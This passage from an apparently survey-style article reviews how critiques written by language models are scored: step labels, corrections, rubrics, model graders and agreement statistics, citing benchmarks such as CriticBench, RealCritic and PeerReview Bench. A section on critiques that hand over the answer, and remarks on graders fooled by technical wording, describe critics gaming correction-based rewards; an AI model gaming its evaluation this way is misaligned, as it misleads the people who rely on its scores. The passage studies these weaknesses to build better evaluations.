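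Models can also make the labels. Rahman and colleagues had a model check each step 16 times and took the majority judgment. They also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. Their labels matched the majority judgment on 89% of the steps and a single check on 76%. These figures aren't corrected for chance agreement, which matters if most steps are correct. In PRM800K, for example, about 73% were.

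Rahman and colleagues also argue that giving the model the right final answer makes its labels worse, because it then approves bad steps that lead to a right answer and rejects good steps that lead to a wrong one. Their results don't support this. The answer seems to have helped, since a critic trained on single checks made with it scored 66.4 on *ProcessBench*, while one trained on single checks made without it scored 63.9. A critic trained on sixteen checks made without the answer scored slightly higher, at 67.5, but it had the benefit of many more checks.

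### Work without steps

Mathematics suits step labels because each step depends on earlier ones and a reader can usually tell whether it follows from them. In other fields, even work that comes in steps can be hard to label. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a model to label the steps taken by systems that search for documents and then answer a question, and compared these labels with a frontier model's. Agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. Reasoning steps were judged on whether they added new and useful information, which is largely a matter of opinion. They made up only a tenth of the comparison, so the 0.12 is imprecise, though it is far below the figure for answers.

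*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was right or identified its specific errors. In some datasets, models inserted the flaws, and people then reviewed and sometimes rewrote them. Models from early 2025 varied widely in how well they could criticise these solutions, and on some tasks the experts did better than the best model. Recchia and colleagues leave open whether a critic trained on mathematical steps would learn to find errors in medicine, law or biology.

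Essays and research plans seldom have steps. Numbering the paragraphs would not solve this, because the argument in paragraph 6 may not depend on paragraph 5, and a weakness may come from how two distant passages fit together. Many serious faults are omissions. If a plan for a drug trial has no control group, no sentence in it is false, and an annotator could attach the fault to the section on recruitment, the section on analysis or the whole plan. The proof about the circle also had an omission, but the experts could point to step 9 because the argument needed the missing part there. Annotators can instead describe the missing control group in words, but a grader then has to decide whether the critic's words describe the same fault.

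## Scoring a critique by the correction it produces

Evaluators can score a critique by using it to correct the work, without matching its words against an expert's. They give the work and the critique to a corrector, a person or model that revises the work, and credit the critique if the revision is right. For the average-speed solution, they check whether the new answer is 40 km/h. Sun and colleagues used revisions as a secondary check on MetaCritique, but other researchers have used them as the score itself.

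### Verdicts and corrections in CriticBench

*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) was an early benchmark that scored both verdicts and corrections. It contained about 3,800 model-written answers, 48.4% of them right, to questions from 15 datasets covering mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, coding and simple algorithmic tasks. Each model under test criticised an answer, then revised it with its own critique available. It got one score for recognising wrong answers and another for the accuracy of its revisions.

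The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, each given a few worked examples. In the last column, the models revised only the answers that were in fact wrong.

| Model | Answering from scratch | Revising the given answers | Revising only the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 74.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.7 | 51.2 | 61.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 58.4 | 49.8 | 56.2 |
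| LLaMA-2-70b | 55.5 | 46.9 | 55.4 |

The 15 models that attempted revisions averaged 46.5%, slightly worse than if they had left every answer alone. Even in the last column, where correct answers could not be made wrong, most of these four models did no better than they would have by answering from scratch. These models are long out of date, but that comparison matters for every later study.

Lin and colleagues judged the critique by its verdict and treated the revision as a test of a separate ability. They chose the verdict because finer scores would have required expensive human annotation or grading by GPT-4.

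### RealCritic's closed loop

Tang and colleagues' *RealCritic* scores a critique by the correction it produces. Graduate students who checked critiques for the paper found many that were poor but reached the right verdict. Because this check used CriticBench's prompts and data, it is direct evidence against scoring critiques by their verdicts. It doesn't show that corrections are a better measure, because the students didn't judge whether successful corrections came from good critiques. The paper supports that link only with examples.

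The critic goes through a solution step by step and stops at the first error. It then gives its verdict and writes a corrected solution that keeps the steps before the error. A program compares the corrected solution's final answer with the known one. The team calls this a closed loop because the critique feeds into a new solution, and that solution's result becomes the critique's score.

The benchmark has 2,093 solutions to problems from five mathematics datasets and three multiple-choice ones, and tests critics in three ways. In self-critique, the model answers a question and then criticises its own answer. For example, one model had to work out how many lawns three people can mow together in two hours. It got 9 because it rounded 2.5 lawns down to 2 for each of the two slower workers. In its critique, the model pointed out that their partial progress also counts, and it then corrected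 the answer to 10, which is right. In cross-critique, the model criticises solutions that other models wrote, about half of which are right. In repeated critique, the model reconsiders its critique over several rounds, each starting with the question "Are you sure your critic is correct?"

These are the average percentages of right answers over the eight datasets:

| Model | Answering directly | After self-critique | After cross-critique |
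|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Only o1-mini, the one reasoning model, gained from criticising its own answers. But its direct answers scored 20.1% on the College Math dataset, where every other model got at least 40%. Perhaps the program misread many of them. Without that dataset, o1-mini's average gain falls from 3.3 points to 0.3. Over repeated rounds of critique, o1-mini kept its gains, while LLaMA, Mistral-Large and the mathematical Qwen model got steadily worse.

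For cross-critique, Tang and colleagues compare the scores with 50%, which a critic would get by approving everything. All six models did well by that standard. But Qwen2.5-72B scored 57.2% when correcting other models' solutions and 64.0% when answering directly, apparently on the same questions. It would have done better to discard the solutions, as would the mathematical Qwen model and GPT-4o. This is at least some evidence that the models didn't solve the problems afresh when critiquing, since they would then have scored higher.

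### Training critics on corrections

When software can check the corrected work, the result can also serve as a training reward that needs no human labels. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for code. The critic wrote a critique of a program, correct or not, a fixed corrector (Qwen2.5-Coder) revised the program, and the critic was rewarded if the revision passed all the tests. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, 7.9% of the corrector's first attempts passed. One round of critique and revision raised this to 8.4% with the untrained critic and 11.8% with the trained one. The trained critic also raised the pass rate of GPT-4o, a stronger corrector, from 20.6% to 23.0%.

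A reward for corrections seems necessary because a critic can get much better at verdicts without becoming more useful. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first trained a critic to imitate selected critiques that had reached the right verdict. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, its verdict accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 51.8% when Qwen2.5-14B, the model it was meant to help, criticised itself. Yet the share of right answers after correction rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critiques often located an error but then gave vague advice.

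The team then trained the critic with the reward

R = J + λS

where J is 1 for a right verdict and 0 otherwise, and S is the share of eight revisions that reach the right answer. S counts only if the critic has rejected a wrong solution, and λ sets its weight. Corrected accuracy rose to 21.2%. However, most of the gain came from J. A critic trained for equally long with λ = 0, so on verdicts alone, reached 19.6%. Both critics gained from the change to reinforcement learning, and the reward for corrections added only 1.6 points. With a stronger base model, it added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and nothing on the other two sets of problems.

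Corrections can also be used to test a critic trained in some other way. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a critic to imitate the feedback that the same model gives when it can see a reference solution. On hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B reached 27.4% after up to 20 rounds of feedback from this critic, and 20.6% with an untrained one. They also tried rewarding a critic based on GPT-5.2's assessment of its feedback, in place of the DeepSeek meta-verifier that Shao and colleagues had used. This had little effect on the corrected answers. DeepSeek's meta-verifier might have worked better, but the result is a reason not to assume that feedback a grader rates highly will also help a corrector.

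### When the corrector doesn't need the critique

A strong solver who reads critique B will probably ignore it, find the real error and answer 40 km/h anyway. Critique B then gets full credit. The basic control is to have the same corrector revise the same work without a critique, as Saunders and colleagues did in 2022. The critique is then credited only with the difference. If a corrector fixes 80% of wrong solutions unaided and 85% with the critique, the critique gets credit for 5 percentage points.

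That difference depends heavily on the corrector. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model plant faults in answers to 500 difficult questions. For example, it changed a command that deleted inactive user accounts so that it deleted all accounts. The strong corrector, Gemini-3-flash, fixed 86.3% of the faults without feedback and 95.6% with it. Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. Feedback on the same faults therefore raised the share fixed by about 9 percentage points for Gemini-3-flash and 35 for Qwen3-8B, so different critics' scores are comparable only if they are measured with the same corrector.

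A weak corrector may fail to use good advice, so it isn't automatically the better choice. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models could retry several times with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, which had access to nearly complete correct answers. Their accuracy still levelled off below what such feedback should have made possible. A good critique can therefore go without credit because the corrector failed to use it. Using several correctors, and several revisions from each, makes the score less dependent on one model's habits.

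The control must also get as many attempts as the model that receives the critique. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) made this comparison for models that take many actions to complete a task. Late in training, on the simulated shopping site WebShop, a second attempt raised the reward by 7.54 points with a critic's guidance and by 0.23 without it, so extra sampling alone can't explain the gain.

But a corrector may benefit just from learning that its work is wrong. Wu and Raghunathan separated the effect of the verdict from that of the critique's content by always supplying the true verdict. In the control, the only feedback was "Your solution appears to be incorrect." On their hard problems, an untrained critic's text added 5.2 points over the control, and the trained critic's text added another 3.2. Comparing against the control gives stronger evidence for the value of the text than comparing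 against the first attempt, which would mix the effects of text and verdict.

A still stricter control is a placebo that looks like a critique. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested this on code models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, using 40 cases that the models had failed to solve. The models had four attempts per case in each condition. They produced a program that passed the public tests in 10 cases when given information about the actual error, and in 12 when given a message of the same form but with no relevant content. The sample is too small to show that the two messages work equally well, and the error information came from running the program, not from a written critique. But without the placebo, someone could have credited the error information with all 10 successes. For written critiques, the placebo could be a critique of a different solution.

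### Critiques that hand over the answer

A critic can also solve the problem itself and tell the corrector the answer. "The answer should be 40 km/h" would probably produce a successful correction, though it doesn't explain why the solver was wrong. That may not matter if the goal is only to get the right answer, but the score is misleading if the critic is supposed to explain errors to a person who can't check the answer.

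Training on corrections encourages this shortcut. Tang, Xiang and colleagues screened their initial training examples for critiques that risked giving away the solution, but the reward they used afterwards does not penalise this. In *RealCritic*, the same model writes the critique and the correction together, so it has the answer whether or not the critique gives it away. *RealCritic* used a second model to look for critics that solved the problem before criticising, or that avoided the errors they had pointed out. Human reviewers checked 100 critiques and found that 98% followed the prescribed procedure. This makes open cheating unlikely, but a critic can follow the procedure and still produce a correction that does not depend on its criticism.

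A better control is to remove the answer from the critique. Without the answer at the end, critique A still defines average speed as total distance over total time, and most correctors could work out the answer from that. Don-Yehiya and colleagues prepared three versions of their feedback for this kind of comparison: one with an explanation of how to fix the fault, one that only identifies the fault, and one that only marks the answer as wrong. One could also give a corrector only the correct answer. If the full critique leads to no more successful corrections than the answer alone, its score is not evidence that the diagnosis helped.

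### Sound work and minor faults

A critic can't improve a solution that is already right, so an average over right and wrong solutions mixes its ability to fix wrong solutions with its ability to leave right ones alone. Xie and colleagues report the two separately. The table gives percentages of all programs on CodeContests after one round.

| Critic | Passing after revision | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
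|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| The same, trained by imitation | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, trained on corrections | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |

The first two critics have the same total, but the second repaired more programs and also broke more. Only 7.9% of the programs were right at the start, and the second critic led the corrector to break more than a third of those. The critic trained on corrections beat GPT-4o only because it broke fewer correct programs. It repaired about 5% of the wrong ones.

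Another control is to use only wrong solutions, so that a model that approves everything scores 0. Tang and colleagues did this for three models, which on average corrected between 37.5% and 41.5% of the solutions. The rates varied widely between tasks. LLaMA-3.1-70B corrected 85.3% of the solutions to grade-school problems but only 18.7% of those to olympiad problems. A test set with only wrong solutions can't detect false alarms about right ones, so it has to be used alongside a set of right solutions.

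Even then, the final answer reveals little about the quality of a critique of a correct solution. Tang and colleagues took their correct solutions from weaker models because these often contain doubtful steps. In one example, a very small model gives the correct answer that 1/2¹⁰ has 10 decimal places but leaves out the calculation. A critic gets full marks whether it approves this solution or points out the gap and repeats the answer. Zheng and colleagues' step labels suggest that such cases are common in difficult mathematics.

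True but minor criticisms raise the same problem, since correcting a unit or a clumsy explanation leaves the final answer unchanged. The obvious control is to check whether the revision fixed what the critique criticized. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a model a description of the right fix and asked it whether each revision had fixed the planted fault. Its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators (a kappa of 0.81), but kappa was only 0.24 for feedback from real conversations, where the right fix was often unknown. This kind of check gives credit for a minor repair, but someone still has to decide how much the repair matters.

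### When the corrected text needs a judge

Checking the correction against final answers or tests means that no grader has to read the critique, so a fluent critique can't mislead one. This protection is only as good as the check, because a program that passes an incomplete set of tests may still be wrong.

Essays, advice and research plans have no such check, so someone has to judge whether the revision is better. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critic when a judge prefers the revised answer to the original. *CriticGen* (2026) compares the two versions on the same rubric item. Its trained model improved 73.2% of answers and made 6.7% worse. Before training, the model improved 69.5%, so training added 3.7 points. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) prompts a model to grade the critique and, separately, to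 check whether the revision followed it. The second check can catch a corrector that ignored the critique, but a revision can also follow bad advice.

Scoring a critique by the revision it produces would help if revisions were easier to judge than critiques, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues give reason to doubt that they are. They had Gemini-3.1-Pro compare revisions made with and without feedback, and looked at cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the planted fault. The judge preferred that revision in 80.9% of these cases when Qwen3-8B had written both, but in only 54.6% when Gemini-3-flash had. In the other cases it chose the faulty revision or called a tie. A critic scored by this judge would often get no credit for a fix that the corrector made only with its feedback.

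Gemini-3-flash showed a related weakness as a judge. When it compared Qwen3-8B's revisions, it preferred the repaired one 87.7% of the time for faults it could fix unaided, and 72.2% of the time for faults it could fix only with feedback. It was therefore less reliable on the faults where a critique helps most. The good agreement with annotators came when the judge had a description of the right fix, which for an open-ended essay is again a reference critique.

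People can also make the corrections. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes an experiment at ICLR 2025 in which a model commented on referees' reviews, and the referees could revise their reviews or ignore the comments. Papers were randomly assigned so that either all of a paper's reviews were eligible for feedback or none were. The untreated group shows how much referees revise without feedback, but counting revisions doesn't show whether the reviews got better.

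## Rubrics and language models as critique graders

To judge whether the referees' reviews at ICLR had improved, someone would have to read them. Evaluators often give that kind of job to a language model. The grades depend on what the evaluators show the model and what they ask it to return.

### What the grader receives and returns

A model grader needs at least the critique and some instructions, which usually include a rubric (a written list of criteria and score levels). Most evaluators add the work under review, because without it the grader can't tell whether a reported fault exists. Some also supply a reference critique or expert comments. The grader returns a score, a category or a ranking, often with an explanation. The explanation is a poor reason to trust the score. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, found that studies of such explanations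 had checked whether they were coherent or stable, but not whether they reflected how the model reached its score.

Evaluators can ask a grader for one overall score or a score for each criterion. Separate scores, like those McAleese and colleagues' labellers gave, help only if the grader judges each criterion separately. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which models confused criteria such as fluency and relevance, or applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the prompt's. Separate scores from such a grader may contain little more information than an overall score.

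The grader can also score critiques one at a time or compare them in pairs. When comparing, it doesn't have to decide what a score of 7 means, but it picks a winner even when both critiques are bad, as with critiques B and C of the average-speed solution. Models tend to favour an option because of its position, so a careful evaluator presents each pair in both orders.

### From expert labels to an automatic scorer

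PeerReview Bench, a benchmark from May 2026, uses a rubric that human experts had already applied. In the study behind it, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists read reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some reviews came from the journals' referees and others from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 separate criticisms, with three questions in a fixed order:

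1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated?
2. If so, is it significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not significant?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the critic give enough evidence for it?

The team called a criticism fully positive if it was correct, significant and well supported. On the average paper, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met this standard, compared with 48.2% for the referee the scientists rated best. That referee was correct more often (92.3% against 86.2%), but more of GPT-5.2's correct criticisms were significant. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the referees had no limit. This probably helped the models, since they could keep to their strongest points.

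To avoid repeating this work for every new model, the team built an automatic scorer with two parts. The first is a model grader that answers the same three questions. It can open the paper's files, view the figures, run the submitted code and search the web, except publishers' sites that might contain the referees' reports. The critic's precision is the share of its criticisms that this grader rates fully positive.

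The second part measures recall against the referees' fully positive criticisms, which average ten per paper. GPT-5.4 decides whether a critic raised the same objection to the same part of the paper. Its decisions matched human labels on 92.7% of 164 pairs. Four papers had no fully positive criticism from a referee, which leaves 78 in the benchmark.

The grader's prompt is more specific than the three questions. The grader is supposed to judge the main point and accept a criticism whose core is valid, even if a supporting detail is wrong. A criticism is significant if acting on it would improve the paper, even if the paper's validity isn't at stake. If the criticism is that something is missing, naming the missing thing counts as evidence.

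Under this prompt, critique A would get a fully positive grade and critique B would fail the first question. The grade for critique C depends on what the grader takes to be its main point. If the main point is that step 3 is wrong, C is correct with a faulty detail. If it is that 30 + 60 is 80, C is incorrect.

The team ran twelve models as critics:

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 | Criticisms per paper |
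|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5 | 38.4 | 50.9 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5 | 39.0 | 50.5 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8 | 35.5 | 48.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 32.3 | 47.4 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.7 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4 | 37.7 | 44.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0 | 29.7 | 43.7 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 32.0 | 41.8 | 4.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 41.5 | 4.2 |
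| GPT-5.4 | 93.8 | 26.6 | 41.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.6 | 22.6 | 35.8 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 | 13.9 | 22.6 | 3.3 |

The F1 ranking partly reflects how many criticisms each model wrote. When the team raised the limit from five criticisms to fifteen, GPT-5.4 wrote about seven per paper, and its F1 rose from 41.4 to 58.6 with no loss of precision. That is well above every score in the table. GPT-5.4 may therefore rank below GPT-5.2 in the table just because it wrote fewer criticisms, not because it is a worse critic.

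### How well the scorer agrees with the experts

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently judged the same criticisms, so 908 criticisms have two expert labels. The team tried three models as graders and compared their judgments with the first scientist's. The table gives the percentage of agreement.

| Compared with the first scientist | Correctness | Significance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
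| Second scientist | 85.8 | 59.9 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9 | 56.7 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0 | 56.9 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 54.0 | 87.4 |

The table supports the team's conclusion that the graders come close to human agreement, but agreement is high because the scientists rarely called a criticism incorrect. Both scientists accepted 743 of the 908 criticisms, both rejected 36, and they disagreed about 129. A grader that always answered "correct" would match the two scientists 88.9% of the time on average, more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (86.6%) or the other two models (about 82%). Agreement on evidence is high for the same reason, since the scientists seldom found the evidence insufficient.

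Agreement corrected for chance depends on the correction used. Cohen's kappa for the two scientists' judgments of correctness is only 0.28, while Gwet's AC1, which the team prefers, is 0.82 for the same judgments. For two categories, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "correct" labels. That is about 0.20 here, compared with about 0.80 for kappa. AC1 avoids the very low values that kappa can give when one label dominates, but it can score a grader highly even if that grader never uses the rarer label. The grader that always answers "correct" would have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.88, which is higher than the AC1 between the scientists.

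A user of the scorer needs to know how often it catches a false criticism. By the team's count, GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 criticisms that both scientists had rejected, and rejected 41 of the 743 that both had accepted. The true numbers may be worse, because those errors total 54, while GPT-5.4's agreement rates imply about 97.

The experts' labels also provide a check on the final scores. The scorer ranks GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro in the same order as the scientists did, although a random ordering of three critics would be right one time in six. It exaggerates the differences:

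| Critic | Fully positive according to the scientists | Precision according to the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The gap between the first and last models is 10 points in the scientists' ratings and 36 in the scorer's. The scorer may have graded new reviews by these models, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. GPT-5.2's precision of 88.9% is therefore poor evidence that scientists would value nearly nine in ten of its criticisms.

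### The grader's typical mistakes

The team read GPT-5.4's disagreements with the scientists and found that its wrongful rejections had a common cause: it treated a partial answer in the paper as refuting the whole criticism. For example, one referee wanted the sample size for each analysis stated in a consistent place. GPT-5.4 rejected this criticism because the paper usually gave the sizes in its results section, but both scientists accepted it because the referee was objecting to the inconsistency.

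The criticisms that GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted mostly used precise technical language. For example, Gemini criticised a paper for estimating correlations that were "mathematically impossible" to recover from its kind of data. This is a real mathematical problem, but the paper's method had dealt with it. Ten of the 13 wrongly accepted criticisms came from models, which had written only 37% of the set. The team also believes that GPT-5.4 was too strict with people, because 29 of its 41 wrongful rejections were of human criticisms. This evidence is weaker because people had written 63% of the criticisms, so 29 out of 41 is only slightly more than one would expect.

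Some mistakes came from grading all the criticisms of a paper in one conversation. For a paper about a light-emitting diode on a chip, GPT-5.4 judged early that a referee had reviewed the wrong paper. It then dismissed his later criticisms for the same reason, including ones about the diode's heating and current limits. Grading each criticism in a fresh conversation would prevent this, but the grader would have to reread the paper each time.

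Adding more graders would probably have helped little. On significance, the three models agreed with each other on 85% to 89% of the criticisms, but with either scientist on only 54% to 65%. A majority vote among them would mostly match any single model's judgment. The models were also poor at recognising contentious cases. The team asked them to predict both scientists' judgments, including any disagreement, by choosing one of ten outcomes. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 44.3% of the time, GPT-5.4 30.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 29.0%. Always choosing the most common outcome, a disagreement about significance, would have been right 32.8% of the time.

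### Rubric items against scientists' own criticisms

PeerReview Bench applies the same three questions to every criticism. Evaluators can instead write a rubric for each piece of work, as *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did for research papers by AI agents. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and stated what a successful one would have to show. Claude Opus 5 turned these conditions into rubrics, which the scientists then corrected. Nine agents each wrote all 15 papers, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine, graded them item by item. None of the 135 papers met every condition.

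These grades are for papers, but a failed rubric item is in effect a criticism, so Lee and colleagues could compare the grader's verdicts with scientists' criticisms. They gave the scientists three anonymous follow-ups to each original paper and asked whether each follow-up had reached its goal, what its major weaknesses were, and whether its quality was anywhere near the original's. They split the answers into single criticisms and checked whether any rubric item covered each one and, if so, whether the grader had reached the same verdict as the scientist. The last column combines the two checks.

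| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Same verdict, if covered | Covered with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it reach the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Is its quality near the original's? | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

The grader did best on what the rubrics were designed to assess and worst on overall scientific quality. In one case, a scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this point, and the grader passed the paper on both because the paper compared its method with a long list of earlier ones, which the scientist hadn't disputed.

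The perfect result in the first row is less impressive than it looks. The same scientists had set the conditions in the rubrics, so their later criticisms weren't fully independent of the rubrics. The comparison also starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it can't reveal faults that the grader invented. If all the scientists' remarks were negative, a grader that failed every paper on every item would have agreed with them every time.

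How evaluators combine rubric items can affect the result as much as how the grader judges each item. Lee and colleagues counted a paper as complete only if it passed every item about required deliverables. By that rule, one of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers was complete. When they required only 90% of the items, eight were.

### Why agreement figures mislead

A grader's scores can correlate well with the correct scores and still be unsuitable for deciding what passes. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short answers to science questions against checklists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct marks were known. The model's totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals, and only 4.7% of its verdicts on individual points were wrong. But it accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1%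 of those present. With a pass mark of six points, a tenth of its pass-or-fail decisions were wrong, and nearly all of these must have been undeserved passes, which would benefit a critic trained with such a grader.

Easy cases can also inflate an average. Suppose that 80 of 100 critiques are plainly good or plainly bad and the grader gets them all right, but it does no better than a coin toss on the other 20. Its accuracy is 90%, although it is useless on the cases where a person would want help. On an easier version of Zhu's test, models from the same family had correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 with the right marks, so Zhu used harder answers so that there would be errors to study. Agreement figures should therefore come with separate results for the difficult cases, or at least for the rarer label.

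Lee and colleagues tested repeatability, which is a separate property, by having two models grade the same 52 papers four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the papers the same overall grade every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 57.7%, although Claude was more consistent on single rubric items. One changed item can reverse an overall grade, and Claude's changes were more often on items that decided the grade. GPT-6 Astra was also perfectly consistent about whether a paper was both honest and complete, but only because it never judged any paper to be both.

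Some reliability statistics hardly describe the grader at all. One of them, KR-20, measures whether the items on a checklist tend to go together. For K items whose marks have an average correlation of ρ with each other, it is roughly

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With Zhu's ten items and an average correlation of 0.098, this gives 0.52. The exact KR-20 was 0.5223 for the model's marks and 0.5231 for the right marks, so a grader that never made a mistake would have looked no more reliable. In simulations with the model's error rate held fixed, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed in quality. Measuring how often the grader is right requires labels known to be correct.

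Human ratings don't always provide such labels. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that correlation with people's scores is good evidence only if those scores measure what they should. They examined three studies that used SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries. Its annotators had compared five summaries at a time and rated fluency from 1 to 5. One study gave its model grader no definition of fluency, another used a scale from 1 to 3, and a third also tried one from 1 to 100. A high correlation under these conditions may show that the model and the annotators preferred the same summaries, without showing that either was rating fluency.

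Finally, a grader can rank critics well while judging single criticisms badly. Suppose 60% of one critic's criticisms and 50% of another's are sound, and the grader judges any criticism correctly 70% of the time. It will accept 54% of the first critic's criticisms (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) and 50% of the second's. With about 320 criticisms from each, roughly the number per model in PeerReview Bench, it would rank the better critic first about 85% of the time. With 10,000 from each, it would almost always rank them correctly, yet it would still misjudge about three criticisms in ten. Pereira and colleagues' study of code review fits this pattern. Its graders largely agreed on which reviewers were stronger, but its main grader often disagreed with developers about single comments.

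Averaging works only if the grader's errors affect both critics equally. If the second critic writes in a more technical style and the grader accepts half of its unsound criticisms instead of 30%, its acceptance rate rises to 60% and it ranks above the better critic. More data would then increase confidence in the wrong ranking. GPT-5.4 tends to accept technical criticisms too readily, which suggests that this could happen in practice.

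### Why use model graders at all

The main argument for model graders is that expert grading takes too long. The scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* spent 469 hours, or about seven minutes per judgment on average. The twelve critics in PeerReview Bench wrote about 3,900 criticisms, so at that rate a single expert opinion on each would have taken roughly another 470 hours. Few teams could do this for every new model, and none could do it at every step of training.

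Experts are also an imperfect standard, at least for judging significance. The two scientists agreed on only 59.9% of these judgments, and each of the three model graders agreed with the second scientist slightly more often than the first scientist did. So replacing one scientist's opinion with a model's would not obviously make these judgments less reliable, though it would make them more uniform. Chehbouni and colleagues criticize model graders, but also think they could make longer and more realistic evaluations possible and spare people from reading harmful or traumatic material.

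A model grader's mistakes can also be easier to find and correct than those of a changing group of human graders. In Zhu's test, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. A team that checked the errors line by line would know which five to rewrite first.

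## When the grader shares the critic's errors

People can correct a grader's mistakes only if they notice them, and the hardest mistakes to notice are the ones that the critic makes too. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked language models about a two-year telephone lease that begins on 1 April 2023 and costs $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. The expense for 2023 is $7,875, nine months' share of the $21,000 total. Suppose a critic objects to this answer because the customer had paid only $3,000 by the end of 2023. The objection confuses payments with expenses. A grader that makes the same mistake will accept the objection, and the critic will score higher because of its error.

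### What shared errors do to a score

Suppose a critic makes 100 criticisms, of which 70 are valid. A grader whose mistakes are unrelated to the critic's accepts 80% of the valid criticisms and 20% of the invalid ones. It accepts 56 valid and 6 invalid criticisms, so it estimates that 62% are valid. A second grader shares the critic's misconceptions and accepts 80% of both kinds. It accepts 56 valid and 24 invalid criticisms, so it estimates that 80% are valid.

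| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms reported as valid | 62% | 80% |
| Truly valid among those accepted | 90% | 70% |
| Truly valid among those rejected | 37% | 70% |
| Kappa with the true labels | 0.56 | 0 |

The grades in the last column carry no information about validity, because a criticism is equally likely to be valid whether the grader accepts or rejects it. If the critic got worse and only 50 of its criticisms were valid, this grader would still report 80%, while the other grader's figure would fall from 62% to 50%. The 62% is also wrong, but it changes with the true share of valid criticisms, so anyone who knows the grader's error rates can correct it.

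In practice, a grader will probably share only some of the critic's misconceptions. Suppose it shares those behind half of the 30 invalid criticisms. It then accepts 56 valid criticisms, 12 invalid ones that rest on a shared misconception and 3 other invalid ones, for a total of 71. The true number of valid criticisms is 70, so the total is nearly right, but the grader has accepted 15 invalid criticisms instead of the 6 it would accept if it shared none of the misconceptions. A plausible total is therefore no evidence that the individual grades are correct.

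A score is circular if it rests on the same judgment that it is supposed to test. For critiques, this can happen in at least four ways:

- The same model writes the critique and grades it.
- A model writes the reference, which then favours critics that resemble it.
- The critic and the grader are different models but have the same misconceptions, perhaps from similar training data.
- People test the grader against labels that a model helped to make.

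Most of the experiments on these problems used answers or summaries, so applying them to critiques takes some inference.

### Models that grade their own work

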